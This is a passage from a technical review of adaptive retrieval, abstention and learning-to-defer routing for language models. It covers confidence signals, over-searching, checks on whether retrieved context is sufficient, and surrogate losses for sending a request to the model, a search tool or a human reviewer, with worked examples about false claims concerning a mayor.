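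On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Adaptive-RAG was almost 8 points more accurate than maximum entropy, probably because the simple methods searched at most once and some questions need a second search based on the results of the first. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore seem too generous when they describe the simple methods as comparable to the pipelines on multi-step questions.

A pipeline can also be accurate without reliably detecting which questions the model can answer. DRAGIN, which resembles FLARE, had the highest accuracy on TriviaQA (66.6%), but its signal was barely better than chance at separating those questions from the rest (AUROC 0.52). Its advantage must have come mostly from something else, such as better queries. Maximum entropy had an AUROC of 0.71 on the same questions, so it is more useful for a router that also has to decide when to abstain.

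Sah and colleagues tested an even simpler signal on models from 2026. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for an answer and a confidence level, and searched if the confidence was below a threshold. They scored answers to 3,000 questions by F1, which here measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. The average F1 was 0.401 without searching, 0.467 with a search for every question and 0.483 with the confidence rule. The rule retrieved 20.4% fewer passages than always searching, but used 28.2% more tokens because the models had to state their confidence first.

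The stated confidence was badly calibrated. GPT-5.5's averaged 85%, but only 36% of its answers exactly matched the reference. Exact matching also penalises correct answers that are worded differently. The best threshold for GPT-5.5 and Gemini was 100%, so the system searched whenever their stated confidence was any lower. With GPT-5.5, it searched on at least 95.8% of the questions in every set.

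The gain of 0.016 over always searching is weak evidence for the rule. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the rule sent all of GPT-5.5's questions to search, as the always-search policy did, yet scored 0.015 higher. Chance, failed calls or differences in the prompts can evidently produce a gap of that size. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Sah and colleagues found a significant difference between the rule and always searching in only three of 18 cases, and one of those favoured always searching. A stronger result is that using confidence to choose which questions to search scored higher than choosing the same number at random in 17 of the 18 cases.

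The timing of a search also matters when a model reasons at length before answering. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) divided a model's reasoning into steps of about 127 tokens and estimated after each step whether the model needed outside evidence. The estimate combined the model's stated confidence, how well the document collection covered the names in the step, and whether several attempts to continue the reasoning agreed. A second trained component then decided whether to search.

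On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need two to four facts, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that used an uncertainty estimate to decide when to search reached an F1 of 71.2% with 1.8 searches per question. An older method that searches after every sentence reached 65.4% with 3.4 searches. When Guo and colleagues replaced the uncertainty estimate with random triggering, F1 fell to 62.7% with the same number of searches. They also examined cases in which retrieval harmed the reasoning. In 31% of them, the evidence arrived while the model was still exploring how to approach the question, and in 18% it contradicted well-founded reasoning.

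### Models trained to search

Since 2025, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to search. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a simple version in *Search-R1*. The model reasons in writing and can put a query between two special markers. The system then pauses the model, runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues reasoning. It can search again or give a final answer, but the total number of actions is limited.

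The model gets a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Nobody tells it which questions need a search, but if searching for a certain kind of fact leads to more right answers, training makes the model more likely to do it again. The researchers exclude the retrieved text from the training calculation so that the model learns to write queries and reasoning rather than reproduce web pages. Across seven sets of questions, the average relative improvement over earlier retrieval methods was 41% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 20% for one with 3 billion. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar way to teach a model to combine reasoning and searching without examples of good reasoning.

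The reward in Search-R1 scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer and doesn't penalise searching. A model that maximises it should therefore search whenever that might help even slightly, then always guess rather than abstain, as on the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Guo and colleagues partly address this by penalising each search and the delay it causes, but their reward still gives the model no reason to abstain. A developer could add Chow's penalties to the reward, with a larger penalty for false statements about real people.

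### Searching too much

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and Duke University, measured how searching affects abstention. The researchers collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and matched these with answerable questions of similar length and subject. Some unanswerable questions ask about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others assume something false, such as that tigers lay eggs, or leave out necessary information, such as which Georgia the user means when asking for its capital.

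In one paper's tests of nine models, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% without search to 68.8% with it, but the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper reports these as changes of 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative. The absolute changes are 13.3 and 7 percentage points.

Much of the fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention accuracy dropped by more than half. The average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. The effect matters for routing, but for most of these models the gain in right answers was several times the loss in abstentions. An operator might still reject that trade where errors do serious harm. The models were fairly old, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and included OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, Kimi-K2, two versions of Qwen3-235B, two Llama models and Mistral-Small-24B.

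When Xie and colleagues gradually raised the number of searches o4-mini could make from 0 to 19, its answer accuracy improved most with the first search and stopped improving after about seven, while its abstention accuracy kept falling. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high had a similar but much smaller effect. Answer accuracy rose from 74.1% to 74.6% and abstention accuracy fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, but the cost per correct response, which counts tokens and searches, nearly tripled. The "deep research" version of o4-mini cost more than 200 times as much per correct response as GPT-4o-mini without search.

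The quality of the documents affected cost far more than accuracy, as these averages for six of the models show.

| Documents searched | Answer accuracy | Abstention accuracy | Cost per correct response, in token equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia from 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia from 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| Noisy web text without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

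Earlier turns in a conversation also affected whether models abstained. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of up to nine turns that ended in the same unanswerable questions. The model abstained less often after a run of answerable questions, but about as often or slightly more often after a run of unanswerable ones. A user who asks a chatbot several easy questions about a mayor and then asks about a rumour may therefore be more likely to get an unfounded answer. A router could avoid this by judging each serious question in a fresh context, with only the details needed to understand it.

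The researchers also sorted the retrieved documents by whether they seemed to support an answer or indicated that none existed. The models abstained on only 16–20% of the unanswerable questions when all the documents seemed to support an answer, but on 89–99% when all of them indicated that there was none. Only 13–22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer, because people mostly write about what is known. This is a particular problem for the fraud question, because newspapers report charges but rarely report that a mayor has never faced one. A search about an innocent mayor therefore mostly returns pages about something else.

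Telling the models that abstaining was acceptable raised abstention accuracy from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered answer accuracy from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding examples of good abstentions raised abstention accuracy to 63.4%. Adding ten artificial documents per question stating that no answer was available, instead of changing the instructions, raised it to only 53.8%, possibly because the search engine ranked them too low. Even with the best instructions, the models answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

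### Whether the retrieved evidence is sufficient

A system therefore needs a separate check on the evidence before it answers. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient for a question if there is some plausible answer given the information in that context. The test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so a system can use it on live requests. Context fails if it is merely on the right topic, or if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

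Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in, and the only document says that Ali lives in Paris. The context is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if the document adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example and instructions for judging sufficiency this way, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

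Without such a check, models often answered simply because they had been given documents. With retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, since retrieval lets a model answer more questions, but the models also answered many questions wrongly when the context was insufficient. They sometimes answered wrongly even when the context was sufficient, so better search can't remove every error.

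Joren and colleagues found that models still got 35–62% of questions right when the context was insufficient, by combining the documents with what they already knew or by guessing well. The team therefore rejected a policy of abstaining on all such questions and trained a simple classifier to predict errors from two signals, the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence. The system answers only if the classifier's score passes a threshold, which an operator can set separately for each use. At most levels of coverage, this improved accuracy by 2–10% over using confidence alone. It didn't help Gemma 27B on a hard set of multi-step questions, where the model was right only 18.4% of the time.

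For serious claims about people, it may be better to require sufficient context before answering, a policy that Joren and colleagues rejected. They list yes-or-no questions among those that models get right without sufficient context, because a guess has a good chance of being correct. The fraud question is a yes-or-no question. An operator could require sufficient context for any statement about wrongdoing and use the combined score for everything else.

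Joren and colleagues deliberately allow context to count as sufficient when it contains a wrong answer, because the system can't identify which answers are wrong. A newspaper article that mistakenly reports that a mayor was charged would therefore pass the test. A dozen articles that don't mention a charge can't establish that there never was one, so the system should abstain rather than deny the charge unless it has searched complete court records.

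A router can also measure confidence again after searching. Repeating the question is less informative then, because a model that reads the same misleading page each time may repeat the same wrong answer. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026) therefore vary the search as well. They rephrase a query, tell the model to treat its earlier results as unhelpful and search again, or have it check its final answer. The confidence score is the share of these altered runs that reach the original answer.

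Across five systems, this method had an average AUROC of 82%, more than 5% better than earlier methods. It needed about three runs where the others used ten, and found an average of 25 different documents per question instead of 16. Using the scores to decide when to abstain improved results by about 5%. But the runs will still agree if every version of the query leads to copies of the same false report.

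### Conflicting, outdated and mistaken sources

When a document contradicts the model's memory, the document may be more recent, or it may be wrong. Which to trust depends partly on the kind of fact. A city can elect a new mayor, so a page dated this month should usually outweigh what the model learned in training. A date of birth doesn't change, so a disagreement about it is a reason to look for another source. The model's memory should never count as evidence for an accusation, as the false claim about Brian Hood illustrates.

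A model may also have learned several answers to the same question. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) distinguishes missing knowledge from conflicting knowledge. A model may never have learned who coaches Forest Green Rovers, a small English football club, but it has probably read about many successive coaches of Chelsea. The paper proposes searching when knowledge is missing and reasoning further when it conflicts, so that in the Chelsea case the model can work out which coach is the most recent.

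The distinction is useful, but more reasoning seems the wrong way to handle facts that change. Chelsea may have replaced its coach since the model's training ended, and reasoning about old text would not reveal that. Dey and colleagues have so far tested only a simpler system, which searches when uncertainty is high, on the old model Llama 2. It beat never searching by up to 5.9% and always searching by up to 3.3%, but those results don't show whether it helps to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently.

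If documents contradict one another, the system should first count the independent sources. Ten websites that copied one agency report count as one source. If a real disagreement remains about something minor, such as the year a library opened, the answer can give both versions. A disagreement about misconduct, such as an accusation against a mayor, is harder to handle because reporting both versions still spreads the accusation. A reasonable policy would be to mention the accusation only if a court record or a news organisation with its own reporting supports it, and to include the mayor's denial.

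An accurate page can mislead if it is outdated. Prosecutors may charge a mayor in March, for example, and drop the case in November. A system that finds only the March report would leave readers with a false impression, so after finding a charge it should search again for the outcome. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, using a seven-year-old copy of Wikipedia lowered answer accuracy by only 0.3 points, presumably because most of the answers hadn't changed. Using a copy from the wrong year reduced accuracy far more when Lewis and colleagues asked who held political office. Checking a page's date is therefore most important for facts that are likely to change, such as who holds an office or whether a politician still faces charges.

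Pages about different people with the same name can pass the test for sufficient context. Joren and colleagues give the example of a question about which sport Mia plays, where one document describes a basketball player from New York called Mia and another describes a volleyball player from California with the same name. They count the context as sufficient because it contains an answer for either Mia. But a system that picks one at random will often describe the wrong person. Before using a page about a mayor, the system should check that the town, the office and the dates match. If the claim is serious, it should discard a page that gives only the name.

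### Citations that don't support the sentence

A citation doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim. An article may mention the mayor and a fraud charge, but the charge may be against the mayor's deputy. A relevance check would pass this article, so the system needs to compare each sentence of the answer with the passage it cites. It can label the support as full, partial or none, as Self-RAG does, preferably with a different model as the judge. If a sentence has only partial support, the system should remove the unsupported part. For example, the answer can't say that police charged the mayor if the article says only that they questioned the mayor.

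For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

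In one error, ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current pope after his death, a mistake that a recent page would have corrected. The companies have since replaced all the models involved, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. They still show that access to the web didn't by itself make answers about the news reliable, and that problems with sources were more common than major errors of fact.

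### Keeping or revising a draft

Many systems draft an answer from memory, search, and then have the model revise the draft. In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) tested this approach by having Llama 3.1 8B draft answers to 25,870 questions and then revise every draft using five retrieved passages, with three search methods. Revision corrected 9.3–13.4% of the drafts and turned 3.1–3.3% of them from right to wrong.

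In one case, the model had correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife. The top passage confirmed this but also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and the model changed its answer to her. Ranking the passages better helped the model correct more wrong answers but didn't reduce the number of right answers it spoiled. These losses don't show up in average accuracy, because a revision step that corrects 3% of drafts and spoils none has the same average effect as one that corrects 13% and spoils 10%. Knowing which drafts to leave alone is valuable only for the second step.

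The researchers trained a model to predict, before any revision, the probability that revising a draft would correct it minus the probability that revising would damage it. The system revises only if the difference exceeds a threshold. Predicting this difference is better than predicting whether the draft is wrong, since a wrong draft may stay wrong after revision. With the best search method, revising every draft raised accuracy from 47.4% to 57.8%, while revising only the drafts selected by the learned rule raised it to 58.8%. The rule still allowed 38–46% of the harmful revisions.

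A simpler method is to write a second answer from the retrieved passages, without using the draft, and then choose between the two. This was about 2 points more accurate for Llama than choosing between the draft and its revision, and about 4 points more accurate for another model, OLMo. Adding the revision as a third choice didn't significantly improve accuracy. Having two separately written answers is also useful for a router, because a disagreement between them is a warning.

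Kashani Motlagh and colleagues count every correction and every error equally. For requests about people, however, a revision that adds an accusation to a harmless draft should need much stronger evidence than one that removes an accusation.

### Returning the source itself

A model can introduce an error when it rewrites even a reliable, relevant source. Let *r* be the chance of such an error, *L* the harm it would do, and *b* the benefit to the user of having a rewritten answer instead of the original. Rewriting is worthwhile only if *b* is greater than *r* × *L*. If the model misstates one source in a hundred and *L* is 100, the expected harm is 1, the same as the harm of not answering at all. A summary is rarely that much more useful than the document it summarises. For a date in a pub quiz, where *L* is 2, the expected harm is only 0.02, and a short answer is clearly better.

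The system should return the original text when the claim is serious and a short passage answers the question, as with a court's verdict, a police statement or a newspaper's correction. Small changes in legal wording can make a statement false and damaging, since a suspect, a defendant and a convicted person are in different legal positions. The original is also better when the user asks what someone said, because a model may turn a paraphrase into an invented quotation.

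Ordinary software should copy the passage from the stored page, because a language model asked to reproduce it can change or omit words. The model can choose the passage, but it needs to include enough of the surrounding text to preserve the meaning. "The mayor took the money" means something different if the next sentence is "the prosecutor alleged, but the jury disagreed". The system should show the publisher, the date and a link, along with any later report of the outcome.

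Returning a source removes only the errors that come from rewriting. The source may still be wrong, out of date or about someone else with the same name, and readers may trust it more because it comes from a newspaper. The system should therefore check it as it would before writing an answer. If a source is too long, too technical or in a language the user can't read, the system needs to summarize or translate it. It can put the summary or translation beside the original passage so that the user, or someone the user asks, can compare them.

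## Learning to choose among generator, retriever and human expert

The thresholds for abstaining and searching came from formulas that an operator fills in by hand. Learning to defer instead trains the router on records of which route answered past requests correctly. Mozannar and Sontag worked out the mathematics for one model and one human expert, and later researchers extended it to include fees, retrieved documents and multiple experts.

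### The deferral loss

Take a question with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a mayor ever faced a fraud charge. Let *x* be the request, *y* the right answer, *h*(*x*) the model's answer and *m* the reviewer's answer. A function *r*(*x*), called the rejector, is 0 if the model answers and 1 if the request goes to the reviewer. The loss of the whole system is then

system loss = E[ 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + 1{*m* ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ]

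where E is the average over requests and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The left-hand term counts the model's errors on requests it keeps, and the right-hand term counts the reviewer's errors on requests it passes on. Putting a constant in place of the reviewer's errors gives Chow's problem.

Each request adds to this average separately, so the best rule minimises the chance of an error request by request. If the model answers, it should pick the most probable answer. The system should therefore defer when

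P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max P(*y* | *x*)

that is, when the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. The reviewer may have information that the request doesn't contain, such as access to a court archive. The rejector then has to learn which kinds of request the archive helps with, without seeing the archive itself.

This version counts every error equally. The general form lets the penalty depend on the request and the answer, so it can penalize a false accusation more than a wrong date.

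### A loss that training can use

Training changes a model's weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. A count of errors gives no such direction, because a small improvement often leaves it unchanged. For example, if the score for the right answer rises from 0.30 to 0.35 while a wrong answer has 0.60, the model still gives the wrong answer. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function used in place of the count.

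The surrogate of Mozannar and Sontag treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The model scores each answer and the option of deferring, and converts the scores into shares *q* that add up to 1. The loss on one training example is

−log *q*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} · log *q*(defer)

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, and it falls as the right answer's share rises. The other term applies only if the reviewer got this example right, and it falls as the share for "defer" rises. If the reviewer got the example wrong, a large share for "defer" only reduces the right answer's share.

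With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, each answer's share settles at its probability of being right divided by the sum of 1 and the reviewer's accuracy. The share for "defer" settles at the reviewer's accuracy divided by the same sum, so the largest share belongs to the option most likely to be right. Suppose "no" is 70% likely to be right, "yes" is 30% likely, and the reviewer is right 90% of the time on such requests. The shares are then 37% for "no", 16% for "yes" and 47% for "defer", so the system defers. If the reviewer is right only 60% of the time, the shares are 44%, 19% and 38%, and the system answers "no".

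A surrogate is called consistent if minimising it also minimises the system loss. This guarantee assumes that the model can learn any function, which no real model can. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, therefore consider a further requirement. If some model of the type being trained would make no errors together with its expert, minimising the surrogate over models of that type should find an error-free one. The 2020 surrogate does not meet this requirement, but Mao et al. proved that other surrogates can meet both. When the expert is right, these surrogates use the combined share of the right answer and "defer", so the two no longer compete.

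### Joint training and separate confidence scores

A simpler approach is to train one model to answer and another to predict when the reviewer will be right, then send each request to whichever of the answering model and the reviewer has the higher estimated chance of being right. With perfect estimates, this is the best rule. But an answering model trained on its own uses part of its limited capacity on cases the reviewer will handle anyway.

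Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the benefit of joint training with two groups of cases and a model that can only draw a straight line between the classes. The expert handles the larger group perfectly. A model trained on all the cases draws a line that suits neither group, whereas a jointly trained model can fit the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. In 200 simulated problems of this kind, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the separate scores, but only when the researchers removed the answer term from the loss for examples that the expert got right. With the standard loss, joint training matched the separate scores.

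On real images with a simulated expert, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy from 2,000 training examples, compared with 62.3% for separate scores. With the full training set, the gap averaged about 1 percentage point. In another test, which simulated a typical human annotator, joint training reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for separate scores. But it sent 48% of the images to the annotator, compared with 21% for separate scores, so some of the gain may reflect more human work.

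Combining a model with a reviewer can also make error rates less equal across groups. In a test on tweets, the model's rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 23 percentage points higher for those in African-American English than for others. The difference was 3 points for the simulated reviewer, but 45 when the two were combined through separate confidence scores. Joint training didn't reduce that difference significantly. An operator should therefore measure errors for each group on the whole system, because the figures for its parts can be misleading.

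Most operators of language models can't retrain the model to suit their reviewers. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) call this the two-stage setting. The model is fixed and counts as one of the experts, so the router is trained alone rather than jointly with the model. It has to predict how well each route will handle each request.

### Several routes with fees

With several routes, the cost of choosing route *j* is usually a weighted error plus a fee. If *e*ⱼ(*x*) is the chance that route *j* gets request *x* wrong, its expected cost is

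*L* · *e*ⱼ(*x*) + fee*ⱼ*

and the best router picks the route with the lowest total. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a newspaper needs facts about a mayor before it goes to print, so abstaining isn't an option, and it measures errors and fees in the same unit.

| Route | Chance of error | Fee | Cost if *L* = 2 | Cost if *L* = 10 | Cost if *L* = 100 | Cost if *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
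| Free generation | 0.20 | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Generation from retrieved evidence | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| Human reviewer | 0.01 | 5 | 5.02 | 5.1 | 6 | 15 |

Retrieval lowers the chance of an error by 0.15 for a fee of 0.5, so it beats free generation once the cost of an error, *L*, exceeds 0.5/0.15, or about 3.3. The reviewer lowers the chance by another 0.04 for an extra 4.5, and is the best choice once *L* exceeds 4.5/0.04, or 112.5. The router should therefore use retrieval if a wrong date of birth costs the newspaper 10, and ask the reviewer if a wrong answer about the fraud charge costs it 1,000.

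These cut-offs depend heavily on the error rates. If the reviewer can see only the web pages that the model sees, and errs 4% of the time, the cut-off rises from 112.5 to 450. At 5%, the reviewer is never worth the fee. For a prominent mayor whose birthday the model gets wrong only 6% of the time, retrieval is worthwhile only when *L* is above 50, so the newspaper should let the model answer from memory. The router therefore needs error rates for the particular request, because an average over all requests can make it choose the wrong route.

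Including abstention would add a row with a constant cost. At an error cost of 1,000, the reviewer's total is 15, so asking the reviewer makes sense only if leaving the question unanswered would cost more than 15. It may for a newspaper with a story to print, but probably not for someone who is just curious. The fee also doesn't account for the chance that no reviewer is available, since reviewers' time is limited.

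### Choosing who answers and what they read

The table lists retrieval as a separate route, but a human reviewer can also use retrieved documents. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a router to choose both who answers and what extra information, called advice, they get. The router makes both choices from the request alone. It incurs one penalty for the expert and another for the source of advice, and it can always choose no advice.

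The best rule has two steps. The first is to find, for each expert, the source with the lowest expected loss, counting errors and fees and allowing for no source at all. The second is to choose the expert whose best option has the lowest expected loss. This can be an expert who does worse unaided, because a news search, for example, may help a language model a great deal but add little for a reviewer who already follows local politics.

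An obvious way to train such a router is to use one smooth loss for the choice of expert, another for the choice of source, and multiply them. This can pick the wrong expert. Suppose expert 1 has an expected cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and expert 2 has a cost of 0.20 either way. The router should choose expert 1 without advice. With exponential losses, the product loss rates an expert with costs *u* and *v* by the smallest value of

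*u*e^(−*t*) + *v*e^*t*

over all scores *t*, which is 2√(*uv*). That gives 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2, so the router picks expert 2 and doubles the cost. The trouble is that a smooth loss never switches an unused option off completely, so the advice that expert 1 would never buy still counts against it.

Treating every pair of expert and source as a separate option avoids this mistake but wastes data. Developers often can't afford to buy every source for every training example. The standard correction gives more weight to the observations they do buy, so if they buy a source for half the examples, each of those observations counts double. The estimate then varies with the number of purchases, even if the option's error rate never changes.

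Montreuil and colleagues reduce this noise with a reference, one fixed expert working without advice, whose result is known for every labelled example. For each other option, the router learns how often that option errs when the reference is right and when it is wrong. Suppose the reference errs on 20% of requests like this one, and another option errs 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% when it is wrong. The option's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%. The router needs purchased advice only to estimate the 10% and the 60%. It accounts for fees at the end, when it compares options.

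The researchers tested this on FEVER, a set of claims to label as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The experts were three language models, and the advice came from four passage-retrieval methods. The table shows the average cost, which is the error rate plus the fees.

| Fee for advice | Reference method | Every pair as an option | No advice allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.555 | 0.563 | 0.627 |
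| Twice the base fee | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.627 |
| Ten times the base fee | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.627 |

Most of the improvement came from allowing retrieval at all, and the new training method added less than 0.01. The fees for experts were at most 0.05, so even the best router led to a wrong label on more than half the claims. The researchers used the same claims to select each router's final version and to test it, so the reported results are probably slightly too good.

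The result on limited data may be more useful to an operator who has to pay for court records. With a budget of 11,248 source observations, buying one source for almost every training claim led to an average cost of 0.601, compared with 0.627 when buying all four sources for a quarter of the claims.

### Underfitting with many experts

Adding an expert can make the system worse in practice, even though the router could ignore it. With several experts, the usual extension of the 2020 surrogate adds a term for every expert who got the example right. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *When More Experts Hurt* that each answer's share then settles at its probability divided by 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies.

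If two answers have probabilities of 70% and 30%, and one expert is right 80% of the time, the answers' shares are 39% and 17%. With twenty such experts, the shares fall to 4.1% and 1.8%. The order is still correct, so the loss is still consistent, but the gap is so small that a model trained on limited data can easily fail to learn it. The model then underfits, meaning it learns the task less well than it could.

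In a test on dog photographs, the researchers simulated experts who each knew five breeds especially well. As the number of experts grew from 4 to 20, the system's error rate rose from 42.7% to 48.0%. Their remedy, PiCCE, keeps only one expert term per example, choosing the expert the model currently scores highest among those who got the example right. With PiCCE, the error rate fell from 42.1% to 41.3% as experts were added. On one set of images labelled by real people, PiCCE lowered the error rate with eight experts from 16.7% to 13.4%.

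According to *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), PiCCE has its own flaw. When several experts are right, training raises the score of the one that already scores highest and lowers the others' scores. A specialist who is right on the same easy cases as a generalist can therefore be scored down early and never recover. A router could then send no requests to the only reviewer who can read court files, because a general search usually finds the same answer.

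In 2025, Mao and colleagues took the kind of loss that uses the combined share of all acceptable options and extended it to several experts. They proved that the extended loss finds an error-free system if one exists among the models being trained. But the simplest version doesn't distinguish a good expert from a mediocre one when both are right on an example.

Montreuil and colleagues instead use one part of the network to estimate the probability of each answer and a separate output for each expert to estimate the chance that this expert is right. The experts' scores are no longer shares of a fixed total, so adding an expert doesn't lower the others' scores. The researchers compared the methods on ten kinds of image, using simulated experts whose knowledge largely overlapped.

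| Method | Accuracy with 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, Montreuil and colleagues | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Model alone, never deferring | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| PiCCE, Liu and colleagues | 85.8% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| Extended 2020 surrogate | 81.5% | 79.0% | 71.2% |
| Combined share, Mao and colleagues | 70.3% | 70.3% | 70.3% |

Only the separate scores did better than never deferring. But the overlapping experts were a hard case for the older methods. The differences were also much smaller with real human answers, where the separate scores reached 96.2%, PiCCE 95.6–95.7% and the model alone about 89%.

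This remedy resembles the separately trained confidence scores that Mozannar and Sontag criticised. If the two parts share no network, training them together is the same as training them separately, and the two methods' accuracies differed by less than 0.1 points on a set of clothing images. Sharing a network added only about 0.4 points. Joint training therefore seems most useful for a small model with little data. For a router that chooses among fixed language models, search tools and reviewers, a separate error estimate for each route is a sensible starting point, and the operator can add a new route without changing the existing estimates.

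### Requests without a single right answer

The theory assumes that every training example has a label giving the correct answer. A date of birth has one, and so does the fraud question if someone has searched complete court records, but a biography does not. Two good biographies of the same mayor can have few sentences in common, and a bad one may contain forty true statements and one seriously damaging false one.

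A graded loss solves part of this problem. Montreuil and colleagues' reference method works with any loss that has a known maximum, such as the share of false statements in a text. Suppose 30% of the statements in the reference route's biography are false, and 50% of those in another route's. The method treats this as a 30% chance that both fail, a 20% chance that only the other route fails and a 50% chance that neither does. The proof covers such losses, but the experiments used only right-or-wrong labels.

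Scoring a biography by its share of false statements would count an invented bribe the same as a wrong year for a library's opening. An operator would have to weight each statement by the harm it could do, and pay people to check the biographies from every route for each training example.

Pictures are harder still, because nobody can list everything a viewer might conclude from one. In a picture of a protest, viewers may draw conclusions from the size of the crowd, the banners or the mayor's expression, and most of these conclusions cannot be checked against a record. A developer could collect labels for narrower questions, such as whether the mayor attended and whether the face is recognisable, but a router trained on those labels would learn nothing about other errors.

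Developers can partly avoid the shortage of labels for ordinary questions. *Routing with Generated Data* (2026) trained routers on questions written by a language model. On four sets of test questions, the best router trained without answers averaged 63.1%, about the same as the best one trained with generated answers (62.9%). A perfect choice of model for every question would have reached 83.0%. But developers would still need true answers to invented questions about a real mayor before they could tell whether the router's choices were safe.

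### Experts that change and costs that nobody knows

Most of the theory also assumes that the experts stay the same. But a provider may replace its model overnight, a search engine returns different pages after an election, and people's accuracy can change within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

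Mou and colleagues designed a router that takes into account how the expert has done recently. They tested it with simulated experts that copied how three real annotators' accuracy changed during a session. The router raised the system's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points over a router that ignored time. Most of this gain came from learning each annotator's usual pattern, because the gains hardly shrank when the router got no feedback on the annotator's answers. Feedback was more useful when an annotator departed from the pattern.

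Such feedback is scarce for claims about people. The router can assess a reviewer only from requests it refers, and only if someone later establishes the truth. If it stops referring requests to a tired reviewer, it can't detect when the reviewer has recovered. The researchers suggest occasional referrals to check, but for an accusation against a mayor this would mean relying on a reviewer the router currently rates as unreliable. An operator could instead test the reviewer with questions whose answers are known.

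The operator can easily look up fees but has to guess error costs, and may want to revise those guesses. A router trained with a single error cost would need retraining whenever the operator changed it. It is better to train the router to predict only error rates, and to apply the error cost when comparing routes, as the reference method does with fees. For the fraud question, the router should predict the rates of false accusations and false denials separately.

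### Results with language models

The applications closest to language models still involve questions with a definite right answer. In *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs*, Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2024) route questions whose answers are words taken from a given text. A small language model answers some of them, and the router sends others to specialised models, each with a weight for errors and a fee. The method improved the balance of accuracy and cost on three sets of questions. It needs the exact start and end of the right answer for every training question, and it assumes that the models do not change.

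*Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) comes a little closer to open-ended writing. The model hands over only the tokens it is unsure about, rather than the whole output, and continues from what the expert supplies. Human reviewers would find it tedious to fill in single words, but the same idea could work for whole claims. For example, a model could write a mayor's retirement speech and refer only the sentence about a trial to a human reviewer.

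Other researchers use the quality of the final answer as the training signal, which also works for questions without a fixed wording. *RAGCompass* (2026) trained a small router to choose among the evidence from five search methods by how useful it was for answering, which raised accuracy by 7.7 points over the best single method. A language model about 13 times as large, given the same evidence and simply told to choose, gained only 0.2 points. It picked whichever evidence came first 52% of the time, while an unbiased model would do so 20% of the time. Training a router on results therefore seems better than relying on a general model's judgement.

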